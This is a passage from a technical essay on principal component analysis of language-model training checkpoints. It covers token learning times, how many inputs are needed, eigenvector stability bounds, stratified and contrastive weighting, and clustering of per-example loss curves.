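Eight of Pythia's 154 released checkpoints come before step 100, so a jump of size d at that point contributes about 7.6d². A jump of the same size halfway through the checkpoints contributes about 38d². If the analyst leaves out the ten checkpoints from steps 1 to 512, only step 0 comes before the early jump, and the jump's contribution falls to about d². Early learning of token frequencies therefore produces the leading component only if it moves the outputs far enough to make up for the small number of checkpoints before it.

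### Learning times of individual tokens

After the unigram stage, different tokens improve at different times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured these times by following the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. Their main run over training steps used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

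ℓᵢ(t) ≈ ℓᵢ(post) + Δᵢ [1 − σ(λᵢ(t − τᵢ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ℓᵢ(post) is the level at which the loss settles, Δᵢ is the size of the drop, λᵢ is its steepness, and τᵢ is the learning time, defined as the middle of the drop. The losses were noisy, and Wang and colleagues allowed Δᵢ to be negative so that the fit could also capture forgetting. They used the sigmoid as a convenient way to locate the main change and didn't claim that learning follows it exactly.

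The distribution of learning times was heavy-tailed, roughly a power law. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. The drops in loss had very similar shapes when aligned by learning time. The distribution of learning times, combined with one average shape, reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell.

In Appendix A.2 of their paper, Wang and colleagues compare learning time with token frequency. The model learned tokens of more frequent types earlier on average, with small fluctuations between frequency groups. The researchers also measured how much context the model needed to reach 90% of its full-context performance on each token. Average learning time kept rising with the amount of context needed, up to the group that needed more than 256 tokens. Frequency and context length may be related, and these comparisons don't separate their effects.

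The spread of learning times affects PCA differently from the shared unigram shift. The previous section showed that separate jumps spread evenly over training give the covariance of a random walk. When the jumps are spread unevenly, the average of hᵢ(s)hᵢ(t) is P(min(s, t)), where P(t) is the fraction of tokens learned by time t. This is the covariance of a random walk that moves fastest when the most tokens are being learned. Frequent tokens shape the early part of the score curves, and rare tokens contribute slow changes later. The curves can look smooth and orderly even if each token improved suddenly and independently of the others.

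No published work on trajectory PCA seems to report how much of the variance comes from tokens of different frequencies, so the size of the effect in a real run is uncertain. Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of one million tokens. Anyone who can match these curves to their token types could use the formula above to compute each frequency group's share of the variance, at least for PCA on per-token losses.

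### Logits that do not affect the prediction

A good fit to the logits may be a poor guide to predictions. In Honarvar's analysis of Pythia-70M, the 20-mode reconstruction from the previous section fitted the logit change on the test texts closely (R² = 0.9668) but never matched the trained model's top token.

Each context was 128 tokens long, and Honarvar recorded the logits only at the final position. The analysis measured how these logits changed between the first and last of the 51 checkpoints, after subtracting their mean over the vocabulary. The subtraction removes any shift common to all the logits, which softmax ignores, so such a shift can't explain the result.

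The two findings are compatible because an R² of 0.9668 leaves 3.32% of the squared change unexplained. With 50,304 logits per context, that equals the total squared change of about 1,670 average logits. A context rarely has anywhere near that many plausible next tokens, so a reconstruction could be badly wrong about all of them and still have a high R², as long as it got the rest of the vocabulary approximately right. In Honarvar's test, the trained model's highest-ranked token was never among the reconstruction's top 50.

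Choosing modes for a better fit can make the predictions worse. The five modes with the largest effect on the outputs gave an R² of 0.728 but never matched the top token, while the five with the most parameter movement matched it in 8.6% of contexts with an R² of 0.134. With all 50 modes, R² rose to 0.9998 and top-token agreement to 77.3%. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the numerical approximation, since a finer calculation using the complete parameter updates raised agreement to 97.7%.

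The leading modes may have captured the unigram distribution and missed the use of context, but Honarvar did not test this. A simple control would be to average the logit change over the validation contexts and use that average as the prediction for every test context. A high R² would show that most of the squared change was common to all contexts.

Honarvar's modes are directions of parameter updates, not principal components of the outputs, so we can't infer from the experiment how many output components would give the same fit or the same agreement. But PCA on full logits also works with squared change, so it weights a change in an implausible token's logit as heavily as an equal change in a likely token's. Recording per-token loss avoids this but makes each input's contribution depend on the target.

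### When dominance is the correct answer

If an analyst wants to know what changed most on ordinary text, common words should count for more, because they make up most of that text. Giving every token type the same total weight would instead measure change on an artificial text in which "the" appears only as often as "heron".

Chung and Kim's experiments give this reply some support. They compared models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 entries, trained on the same data with the same method. With the largest vocabulary, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from about 11.2 to 13.4, but the overall loss still fell from 3.179 to 3.136 because predictions of the 2,500 most common words improved. Those words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss, which is about their share of the text. Chung and Kim also found that the same words cover roughly 75% of the tokens in common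 benchmarks, and argue that this is why the improvement carries over to those tests. Removing the influence of frequent words would therefore exclude much of these models' improvement from the analysis.

The reply justifies counting positions equally, but not counting all 50,304 logits equally at each position, since the frequency of words in ordinary text doesn't determine how much an implausible token's logit should matter. It also doesn't help an analyst looking for a rare behaviour. In the invented example, everything that analyst needs may be in the rare group's 3% of the variance.

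## How many inputs are needed?

The number of inputs an analyst needs depends on what they are looking for. A few hundred contexts may be enough to determine the shape of the first component if nearly all of them contribute to it. A behaviour that appears in one context out of 100 requires thousands of contexts, unless the analyst can find the ones where it appears and sample them separately.

### G as an average

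Suppose the analyst draws n contexts independently from some distribution and weights them equally. Dividing G by n turns it into an average and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged:

Ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ, where Aᵢ = FᵢFᵢᵀ

Centring subtracts means over checkpoints, not over inputs, so Aᵢ depends only on context i. The matrices Aᵢ are therefore independent draws. Ĝ is an estimate of their expected value Γ, the matrix that an unlimited supply of contexts would give. The expected squared error is

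E‖Ĝ − Γ‖² = E‖A − Γ‖² / n

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The typical error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many contexts, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

The numerator measures how much the contexts differ from one another. If every context gave the same matrix, one context would be enough. A few contexts with enormous output changes can make the numerator large, and the error then stays high even in a big sample. The same problem affects the matrix Bernstein inequality, a standard bound covered in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), because the inequality requires a limit on the size of every term in the sum.

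A sharper result for Gaussian data doesn't depend on the number of checkpoints. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2015), in *Normal approximation and concentration of spectral projectors of sample covariance*, define the effective rank r of a covariance matrix as its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. In trajectory PCA, this is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) gives their result that, when n is larger than r, the error relative to the largest eigenvalue is about √(r/n), up to a constant factor. The first component of Hoogland and colleagues' language model explained 56% of the variance, so r is about 1.8. With 10,000 contexts, √(r/n) is 1.3%.

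This result is probably too optimistic for language models. It assumes Gaussian data with mean zero, whereas the loss on a token may fall sharply in a few contexts and barely change in the rest. But it shows that having thousands of checkpoints doesn't by itself require thousands of contexts.

### Many positions in one text

The 1,000 positions in a 1,000-token text are not independent inputs. They share a topic, an author and often the same names and phrases, so their outputs tend to change in similar ways during training. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household.

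If the analyst records b positions from each text, and ρ is the correlation between the matrices Aᵢ at two positions in the same text, the variance of the average is larger than for independent positions by a factor of

1 + (b − 1)ρ

With 100 texts of 1,000 positions each and a hypothetical correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 51, so the 100,000 positions are worth only about 1,960 independent ones. Recording more positions per text hardly helps, because a text can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent positions, or 20 in this case. Recording 20 positions per text already gives the equivalent of about 10 independent ones. Recording all 1,000 takes 50 times the storage and less than doubles the information.

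Hoogland and colleagues avoided the problem by taking each of their 10,000 tokens from a different sequence. Honarvar used 128 Pythia contexts with one position each, which gave 6.4 million logits per checkpoint, but the sample size that determined sampling error was 128.

Even separate texts may depend on one another. If pages from one website share a template, for example, it is safer to treat the website as the independent unit.

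### When components are unstable

A small error in Ĝ can still produce a large error in a component if its eigenvalue is close to the next one. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form of the standard bound. Let θⱼ be the angle between the j-th eigenvector of Ĝ and the j-th eigenvector of Γ, and let λⱼ be the j-th eigenvalue of Γ. Then

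sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖Ĝ − Γ‖ₒₚ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

The operator norm ‖·‖ₒₚ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The sine of the angle is at most twice the error in the matrix divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. For the first component, this is the gap to the second eigenvalue.

The gap between eigenvalues matters because when two are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is equally valid, and sampling error determines which pair the analyst gets. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small error can still rotate the pair by a large angle.

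The table illustrates how much this can matter, using the rounded shares of variance that Hoogland and colleagues reported in place of the unknown eigenvalues of Γ. It assumes an error in Ĝ of 1% of the total variance, which is an invented figure.

| Model | Component | Share of variance | Gap to nearest share | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | First | 56% | 41 points | 3° |
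| Language | Second | 15% | 8 points | 14° |
| Linear regression | First | 65% | 57 points | 2° |
| Linear regression | Second | 8% | 3 points | 42° |

The same sampling error that barely moves the regression model's first component could rotate its second by up to 42°. Later components are usually even more sensitive to this error. In a long random walk, where the shares fall as 1/j², the gap between the fourth and fifth shares is 33 times smaller than the gap between the first and second, so guaranteeing the same angle would take about 1,100 times as many contexts.

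When two components have similar eigenvalues, the analyst can treat them as a pair. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the corresponding bound for the subspace spanned by the first d components. The only eigenvalue gap in that bound is between λ_d and λ_{d+1}, so the second and third curves can mix while the space spanned by the first three stays stable.

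These are worst-case bounds, and the actual rotation is often smaller. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the sine of the angle is half the bound. If the right-hand side is greater than 1, the bound gives no information.

### Sixteen sequences of linear regression

Little published work tests how the number of inputs affects trajectory PCA on transformers. The clearest test is in Appendix C.5 of Carroll and colleagues' paper. Their main analysis used 512 sequences with 16 predictions each, or 8,192 columns. They repeated the PCA with 1, 4, 16 and 128 sequences, each set containing the previous one, and plotted the first four components over training.

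The appendix describes the curves from 16 sequences as "already somewhat resembling" those from the full set of 512. The main text makes the stronger claim that the results are insensitive to the number of sequences from 16 upwards. The researchers compared the plots by eye and gave no measure of the difference. They also showed only one series of nested sets, so it is unclear how much the curves would vary between different random draws of 16.

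Sixteen inputs is not a general rule for language models, because all the sequences came from one task and differed only in their random numbers. Web text varies much more, which makes the numerator in the error formula larger.

Every sequence also tested the behaviour of interest. Carroll and colleagues found that the third, fourth and fifth predictions contributed most to the second component, which separated memorized tasks from general regression. Each sequence has these three positions, so 16 sequences supplied 48 of these predictions. If only one language-model context in 100 involves a behaviour, an analyst would need 1,600 random contexts to expect 16 relevant ones.

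The PCA combined 24 models, each with 2,203 checkpoints. Differences between the models contributed to its components, so the result may not hold even for a single regression run.

### Rare behaviours

Suppose that one context in 100 shows a behaviour. A random sample of 128 contexts contains on average 1.28 examples, and the probability that it contains none is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of such samples would therefore contain no examples of the behaviour. About 300 contexts give a 95% chance of at least one example, but one example is a poor basis for a curve. A sample of 10,000 contexts would contain 100 examples on average, and usually between 80 and 120.

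Rare words are even harder to cover. Under the Zipf formula from the previous section, the token type at rank 10,000 fills about one position in 114,000, so it would take more than 11 million positions to get 100 examples of it on average.

The behaviour's measured share of the variance also varies from sample to sample. In the previous section's invented example, rare inputs made up 1% of positions and 3% of the variance. Among samples of 128 positions, 28% would contain no rare inputs, so the rare group's measured share would be zero, while about 4% would contain four or more, giving a share of roughly 9% or higher.

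An overall score can be precise with 128 contexts. In an analysis of Pythia-70M, Honarvar drew 2,000 new samples from the 128 test contexts, with replacement, and recomputed the R² of the 20-mode reconstruction for each sample. The 95% interval ran from 0.9662 to 0.9673. The modes stayed fixed throughout, so the interval does not measure their stability. It also can't reflect behaviours absent from the 128 contexts, because resampling only repeats contexts already in the sample.

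An analyst has to check stability and coverage separately. The first component may be the same in every sample of inputs because it depends on common text, even when a rare behaviour is missing from all the samples.

### Oversampling with corrective weights

An analyst who can recognise the rare contexts in advance does not need to run every checkpoint on 10,000 random contexts. For example, a short program can search millions of texts for a repeated phrase without running the model. The analyst can then sample extra rare contexts and reduce their weights so that, together, they still count in proportion to their natural frequency.

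Let p be the natural share of the rare stratum, and suppose the sample contains n₁ rare contexts and n₂ others. The weights are p/n₁ for each rare context and (1 − p)/n₂ for each of the others, which gives

Ĝ = p × (average of Aᵢ over rare contexts) + (1 − p) × (average of Aᵢ over the others)

The expected value is still Γ, but the estimate of the rare part is more accurate. If p is 1% and the sample has 1,000 contexts of each kind, the estimate of the rare part uses 1,000 examples instead of the 20 that 2,000 random contexts would contain on average, so its sampling error is about seven times smaller. The estimate of the common part uses 1,000 contexts instead of 1,980, so its error is about 1.4 times larger.

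Unequal weights have a cost, which the statistician Leslie Kish summarised as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For four inputs with weights 1, 1, 1 and 3, this is 6²/12 = 3, so the four are worth three equally weighted ones. *weightflow* (2026), which describes survey-weighting software, writes the same quantity as n divided by a "design effect" of 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. In the sample of 2,000, each common context has 99 times the weight of a rare one. The effective sample size is

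(1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 99)² / (1,000 × 1² + 1,000 × 99²) ≈ 1,020

The figure of 1,020 is a rough guide to the precision of the overall average, and it doesn't mean that the analyst has wasted nearly half the sample. As *balance* (2023), a paper on a similar software package, points out, Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity under study. They are closely related when the analyst oversamples a behaviour on purpose. Within the rare stratum all the weights are equal, so its effective sample size is 1,000.

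The method depends on a good estimate of p, which the analyst can get by counting rare contexts in a large random sample of text. It also depends on recognising every rare context. If the search finds only exact repetitions, paraphrases remain in the other stratum, where they are as scarce as before.

Corrective weights do not make a rare behaviour more prominent. If it truly accounts for 3% of the variance, its share will stay near 3%, and the first component will look much the same. The section "How do weights and strata change the components?" covers weights that deliberately raise this share, which change what the PCA measures.

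### When to stop adding contexts

No fixed number suits every analysis, but an analyst can check whether a sample is large enough. The analyst first decides how many components to interpret and how large an angle to tolerate, such as 10°, then randomly splits the contexts into two halves, keeping all positions from the same text together, and computes a separate Ĝ for each half.

The two halves contain different inputs, so we compare their eigenvectors, which have one entry per checkpoint, rather than their loadings. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are the first d eigenvectors from each half, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. For example, if d is 2 and the singular values are 0.999 and 0.90, the angles are about 3° and 26°, so the two planes nearly share one direction but differ in the other.

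This test is stricter than it looks, because the two matrices typically differ by twice the error of the full sample. Each half has only n/2 contexts, and both estimates contain error. For small angles, the subspaces from the two halves also differ by about twice the typical error of the full-sample subspace.

The two halves of a single split can agree by chance, so the analyst should next run a bootstrap. This means drawing n contexts from the sample with replacement, recomputing the components, measuring the principal angles to the full-sample subspace, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The analyst must resample whole texts, or whole websites if pages from one site depend on each other. Resampling single positions would treat them as independent and make the components look too stable. If a stratum was oversampled, the analyst should resample within each stratum and keep the weights.

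Both checks can pass because the sample has no examples of a rare behaviour. The analyst should therefore repeat them within each stratum of interest and report how many independent contexts each one contains. Once the angles are fairly small, doubling the sample should reduce them by a factor of about 1.4. If they stay large because two eigenvalues are nearly equal, interpreting the two components together is usually better than adding more contexts.

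Stable components may still be meaningless. If every output followed its own random walk, PCA on two large halves of the inputs would produce nearly the same smooth waves. The checks also use a single training run, so they can't show whether the components would reappear with another random seed.

Storage is proportional to the number of checkpoints times the number of recorded tokens times the number of outputs stored per token. For Pythia's 154 checkpoints and 10,000 recorded tokens, per-token losses take 1.5 million numbers, or about 6 megabytes at four bytes each. Full logits take 77 billion numbers, or about 310 gigabytes. To avoid storing the logits, the analyst can process the contexts in batches and save only the 154-by-154 matrix Aᵢ for each context. The matrices for 10,000 contexts take just under a gigabyte and are enough to run the split-half and bootstrap checks.

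## How do weights and strata change the components?

The corrective weights in the previous section compensate for oversampling, so PCA still describes ordinary text. An analyst can also choose weights that deliberately change what PCA describes, for example so that a rare behaviour counts for more than its natural share. To do this, the analyst sorts the inputs into strata, computes a temporal Gram matrix for each one, and combines them:

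G = Σₛ vₛ Gₛ, where Gₛ is the sum of FᵢFᵢᵀ over the inputs in stratum s

Most of the schemes below amount to a rule for choosing vₛ. No one seems to have published a test of any of them on language model checkpoints, so what we know about their effects comes from algebra and other uses of PCA.

### A common group and a rare group

Suppose that the outputs on all the common inputs follow one curve over training, a, and those on all the rare inputs follow another, b. Both curves have mean zero and length one. Their cosine c is 1 if the two changes have identical timing and 0 if their timing is unrelated. If α and β are the weighted variances of the two groups, then

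G = α a aᵀ + β b bᵀ

This matrix has at most two components. Their eigenvalues add up to α + β and multiply to αβ(1 − c²), so they must be

λ = ½ [(α + β) ± √((α − β)² + 4αβc²)]

If c = 0.6, weights of α = 0.98 and β = 0.02 give eigenvalues of 0.987 and 0.013. The second component then holds only 1.3% of the variance, less than the rare group's 2%, because b partly overlaps with a. Equal weights (α = β = 0.5) give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, so the second component holds 20%, the most that any weighting of these two groups can give it. In general, the maximum is (1 − c)/2, so for two curves with a cosine of 0.9 the second component can hold at most 5%.

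Equal weights don't make the second component a picture of the rare behaviour. By symmetry, the two components now follow a + b and a − b, so one shows what the groups have in common and the other shows how they differ. The second component actually looked more like b under the original weights, when its cosine with b was 0.79, compared with 0.45 under equal weights. The first component was then almost identical to a, which left the second to capture the part of b that a doesn't explain. Raising the rare group's weight makes it more prominent but mixes its curve with the common one. (With real data, a component holding 1.3% of the variance would also have to compete with many small components from common text.)

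If a = b, then G = (α + β) a aᵀ for any weights, so no weighting can separate the groups in time. The loadings still show how far the outputs moved on each input. Saving checkpoints more often would help only if the two changes happened at slightly different times and the existing checkpoints were too far apart to show the difference.

### Balancing inputs and strata

To compare the weighting rules, suppose there are 9,900 common inputs with a squared movement of 1 each and 100 rare inputs with a squared movement of 2.02 each. This gives the 98% and 2% shares used above. In the table, c is still 0.6 and nₛ is the number of inputs in a stratum. The signs of the cosines are arbitrary, so the table omits them.

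| Rule | Weight of an input | Rare group's share of variance | Second component's share | Cosine of b with first component | Cosine of b with second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per input | 1 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Equal variance per input | 1/‖Fᵢ‖² | 1% | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 1/√nₛ | 17% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Equal total weight per stratum | 1/nₛ | 67% | 17% | 0.97 | 0.25 |
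| Equal variance per stratum | 1/tr(Gₛ) | 50% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Frequency weighting gives each input the weight f^(−γ), where f is the share of inputs in its stratum and γ is tunable. Setting γ to 0 weights all inputs equally, and setting it to 1 gives every stratum the same total weight.

When each token type is its own stratum, the exponent γ has a large effect. Under the Zipf formula with 50,304 types, the 100 most common types hold 45% of the total weight at γ = 0, about 4% at γ = 0.5 and 0.2% at γ = 1. Raising γ also increases sampling error. In a large sample, Kish's effective sample size falls to about 35% of the number of positions at γ = 0.5 and about 18% at γ = 1. At γ = 1, about 98% of the weight belongs to types that would each appear less than once on average in a sample of 10,000 positions, so the components would depend heavily on which rare types happened to be in the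 sample. No theory determines the right exponent, so it makes sense to report results for several.

Equal total weight per stratum gives the rare group two thirds of the variance in the example, because outputs on the rare inputs move further. Equalizing the variance requires dividing each Gₛ by its trace, which makes the weights depend on the outputs as well as the sample. If outputs barely changed on one stratum, this division magnifies small fluctuations there until they contribute as much variance as real learning on other strata.

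Scaling every input to equal variance has the opposite effect on the rare group, cutting its share from 2% to 1%. This rule is useful when a few inputs with very large changes would otherwise determine the components. But it discards the difference between an input on which the network learned a lot and one on which it barely changed.

### Multiple factor analysis

Brigitte Escofier and Jérôme Pagès developed multiple factor analysis around 1980 for data in which several tables, or groups of columns, describe the same observations. In *Multiple Factor Analysis*, Pagès presents balancing these groups as the first problem to solve when analyzing them together. For training checkpoints, the observations are the checkpoints, and each stratum of inputs supplies one table.

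Abdi, Williams and Valentin (2013), in *Multiple factor analysis*, describe the method in full. The analyst runs PCA on each table separately, divides the table by its first singular value, joins the scaled tables and runs PCA again. In terms of G, the weight is

vₛ = 1 / λ₁(Gₛ)

where λ₁(Gₛ) is the largest eigenvalue of the stratum's matrix, or the square of its first singular value. Abdi and colleagues compare this to a z-score, which divides a variable by its standard deviation. After scaling, the first component of every table has the same size, so no table can dominate the result just because its leading component is large.

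In the two-group example, each group has only one curve, so the method gives the same result as equal variance per stratum. The two rules differ when one stratum's variance is spread over more curves. Suppose two strata each have a total variance of 1, but the first has it all on one curve and the second splits it equally over ten uncorrelated curves. The largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, so the second stratum gets ten times the weight and 10/11 (91%) of the total weighted variance. The analyst may want this if the ten curves measure ten different behaviours, but it is a bad result if they are noise.

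Abdi and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data in which ten assessors rate 12 wines on four to six scales each. After scaling, each assessor's table contributes between 9.6% and 10.5% of the first component, but between 4.9% and 22.4% of the second. The largest contribution to the second comes from an assessor who used only four scales. The method prevents one table from dominating the first component, but it doesn't balance the later components, which are often the ones of interest when searching for rare behaviours.

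Multiple factor analysis also has a partial remedy for the mixing of curves. Each stratum has its own partial scores, which show the common component as it appears in that stratum alone. For S strata and a component with column u and singular value σ, the partial scores of stratum s are

S vₛ Gₛ u / σ

The average of these curves over the strata is the ordinary score curve. In the two-group example with equal weights, the first component's scores follow (a + b)/2, but the partial scores are a for the common group and b for the rare one. Real strata contain more than one curve, so their partial scores will usually be mixtures too. They are still worth plotting because they show whether a bend in the ordinary score curve comes from every stratum or only one.

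Before combining two strata, an analyst can measure how similar their matrices are with the RV coefficient, which Abdi and colleagues define as

RV = tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) tr(G₂²))

The RV coefficient ranges from 0 to 1. In the two-group example it equals c², or 0.36. At 1, the two matrices are proportional, so their relative weights can't change the score curves. A high value doesn't mean that the network uses the same mechanism on both strata, because two large strata of unrelated random walks would also have an RV close to 1.

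An analyst can also leave a stratum out of G, so that it doesn't shape the components, and project it onto them afterwards, as Abdi and colleagues do with chemical measurements of the wines. For checkpoints, this would show how well the components of ordinary text explain a small set of synthetic inputs.

### Standardising coordinates and allowing for noise

PCA users often standardise every column, which means dividing it by its standard deviation. The lecture notes *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) describe this as giving each variable equal weight, and refer readers to Rao (1964) and Greenacre (1984) for PCA with general weights on rows and columns. If Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that holds one over the variance of each output coordinate for input i, standardising replaces FᵢFᵢᵀ with

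Fᵢ Dᵢ Fᵢᵀ

When each input has one output number, as in PCA on per-token losses, standardising the columns is the same as giving each input equal variance. With full logits, it gives every vocabulary entry at every position the same variance, including tokens to which the model never assigns much probability. In the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, standardising would assign nine tenths of the variance to the 72 outputs that aren't predictions, if all 80 outputs changed during training. Standardising makes sense for columns measured in different units, such as height and weight, but logits already share a unit.

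Outputs can also differ in how noisy they are. Hong, Fessler and Balzano (2018), in *Optimally Weighted PCA for High-Dimensional Heteroscedastic Data*, study samples that all contain the same underlying components plus different amounts of noise. Their weighted covariance matrix has the same form as G if each output's curve over the checkpoints counts as one sample. The natural choice would be to weight each sample by 1/v, where v is its noise variance. They prove that this is not the best choice for recovering a component. For a component with variance q, the best weight is proportional to

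1 / (v(q + v))

For example, if q is 1 and two samples have noise variances of 1 and 4, the cleaner sample gets four times the weight of the other under inverse-variance weighting, but ten times under the best weighting. Because q differs between components, no single set of weights is best for all of them.

The result can help an analyst choose weights within a stratum when some outputs fluctuate erratically between checkpoints. It doesn't help with the balance between common and rare inputs, because Hong and colleagues assume that every sample is a noisy view of the same components, and a rare behaviour may be absent from the common inputs.

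Weights can apply to checkpoints as well. *Multivariate Analysis of Mixed Data* (2014), which describes a software package for PCA, shows how to include both kinds of weight by multiplying the rows and columns of the table by the square roots of their weights, then running an ordinary singular value decomposition. If the checkpoints have unequal weights, the analyst should also subtract weighted means when centring the columns.

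Carroll and colleagues tested a related choice, the checkpoint schedule. They repeated their PCA of regression transformers with only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which cluster early in training, and then with only the evenly spaced ones. The logarithmic set gave curves similar to those from all the checkpoints, but the evenly spaced set gave noticeably different curves. The researchers suggest that different patterns of change dominate when all periods of training count equally. An analyst who reweights the inputs should therefore keep the checkpoint schedule fixed, or it will be unclear which choice changed the components.

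### Separate PCA and contrastive PCA

The simplest alternative to weighting is to run PCA on each Gₛ separately. In the two-group example, this recovers a and b exactly. Common text can't outweigh the rare stratum, and the analyst doesn't have to justify any weights between strata. But the strata don't share a set of components. The second component of one stratum may correspond to the third of another, or to a mixture of several, and the components of a small stratum have more sampling error. Separate PCA also doesn't remove ordinary learning from the rare stratum. A passage with a repeated name still contains common words and grammar, and learning these may dominate the stratum's components too.

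Contrastive PCA tries to subtract that shared learning. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, start with a target dataset that contains the pattern of interest and a background dataset that contains only the variation they want to remove. They take the leading eigenvectors of the target's covariance matrix minus a multiple of the background's. For checkpoints, the corresponding matrix is

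G(contrast) = G(target) − κ G

where κ is zero or more and each matrix is an average over its own inputs. The target might be texts with repeated passages, for example, and the background similar texts without them.

In one experiment, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two components of ordinary PCA reflected the grass and barely separated the digits. When they subtracted the covariance of other grass photographs with κ = 2, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bicycles or sky worked about as well as a background, so the background only needs a similar covariance structure.

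The two-group example shows how much depends on κ. Suppose that half the variance in the target comes from the common curve a and half from b, so that

G(target) = 0.5 a aᵀ + 0.5 b bᵀ

and that the background matrix is a aᵀ. With κ = 0, the leading component follows a + b and has a cosine of 0.89 with b. With κ = 0.5, the subtraction is exact and the component is b itself. As κ grows further, the component turns away from a until it is perpendicular to it, and its cosine with b falls to 0.8. An analyst who subtracts too much therefore loses the part of the rare behaviour that happened at the same time as ordinary learning.

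Nobody knows the exact value in advance, so Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, group those that give similar components, and show one result from each group. Exact recovery would also require the common and rare changes to move the outputs in unrelated directions. If both affect the same logits in the same inputs, the target matrix contains cross terms in abᵀ and baᵀ, which the subtraction does not remove.

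A very large κ is especially risky for checkpoints. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) warns that the method then looks for directions that minimise variation in the background instead of maximising it in the target. In the limit, it keeps only directions in which the background doesn't vary at all. 154 checkpoints allow at most 153 independent centred curves, and thousands of background inputs will normally vary at least slightly along every one of them, so no such direction is left. With a large but finite κ, the leading component is likely to be a curve along which the background barely moves, such as a rapid alternation between neighbouring checkpoints.

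Subtraction also amounts to giving the background inputs negative weights. The contrast matrix can therefore have negative eigenvalues, which make the usual percentages of explained variance meaningless. It is safer to report the variance of the target and the background separately along each contrastive component.

### Choosing the strata

The simplest strata use properties that an analyst can determine without running the network, such as the frequency of the target token, its position in the text, and whether the preceding words appeared earlier in the same text. Position is useful because the network has far more context when predicting the 500th token than the tenth. The section "Which inputs bring out memorization?" covers strata based on the number of copies in the training data.

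These properties overlap. Names, for example, tend to be rare words and to repeat within a text, so a contrast between rare and common targets may partly reflect copying. An analyst can cross the properties, for instance by comparing repeated and unrepeated rare words at similar positions, but the number of strata grows quickly. Five frequency bands, four position bands and two repetition groups make 40 strata, and some will contain very few inputs.

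Another option is to group examples whose losses change together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on 5,000 output digits throughout training and clustered the loss curves. The clusters largely matched the digits' positions in the answer, because the model learned the positions at different times. They did not isolate the digits that involved a carry (a one added from the column to the right), which made up at most 51% of any cluster.

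The loss curves for digits with and without a carry looked very similar, as in the case where a and b nearly coincide. So weighting the carry digits more heavily in a PCA of per-token losses would hardly help separate them.

To find carrying, Kangaslahti and colleagues used information that the loss curves alone don't contain. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in loss into parts that come from movement along different directions in parameter space. For a direction d and an example x, the main part is

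⟨d, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ ⟨d, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along d, and the second is how far training moved the parameters θ along d. The method also adds a small correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the overall loss was sharply curved and added up the changes over training to get one curve per example and direction. They clustered the curves for each direction separately, so one example can belong to several clusters. In the best cluster, 97% of the digits involved a carry.

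The comparison between 51% and 97% is somewhat uneven. Clustering the exact losses produced only two clusters, while POLCA reported the best cluster from up to 50 directions. For each direction, the researchers also discarded the digits whose loss increased along it, which on average were almost half of the digits. Random directions produced a cluster with 90% carries, so finding carries doesn't depend strongly on the choice of directions. But only 3% of the clusters from random directions showed a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with 36% for POLCA.

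Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as commas after parenthetical phrases. The exact loss curves gave only two clusters, one for padding tokens and one for tokens that continue a noun. The automatic labels used only the parts of speech of the target token and the three tokens before it, so the method may have found other groups that these labels couldn't describe.

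Along some directions, the loss fell on one cluster and rose on another. In one case, one cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases that do not. Averaging the two clusters would hide much of this movement. In a Gram matrix built from the clusters' loss curves, opposite movements with the same timing would still add up instead of canceling.

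If an analyst forms strata by grouping inputs whose losses fell at the same time, a component with that timing is no longer independent evidence of a stage in training. It is better to use these strata to suggest a describable property, such as carrying in arithmetic, and then sort new inputs by that property before running PCA.

### Regrouping in modular multiplication

Whether a pattern is visible can depend on how the inputs are described. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Xu found the leading directions of recent parameter updates rather than applying PCA to outputs, then moved the parameters slightly along each direction and measured how much the network's internal activations changed for every possible pair of input numbers.

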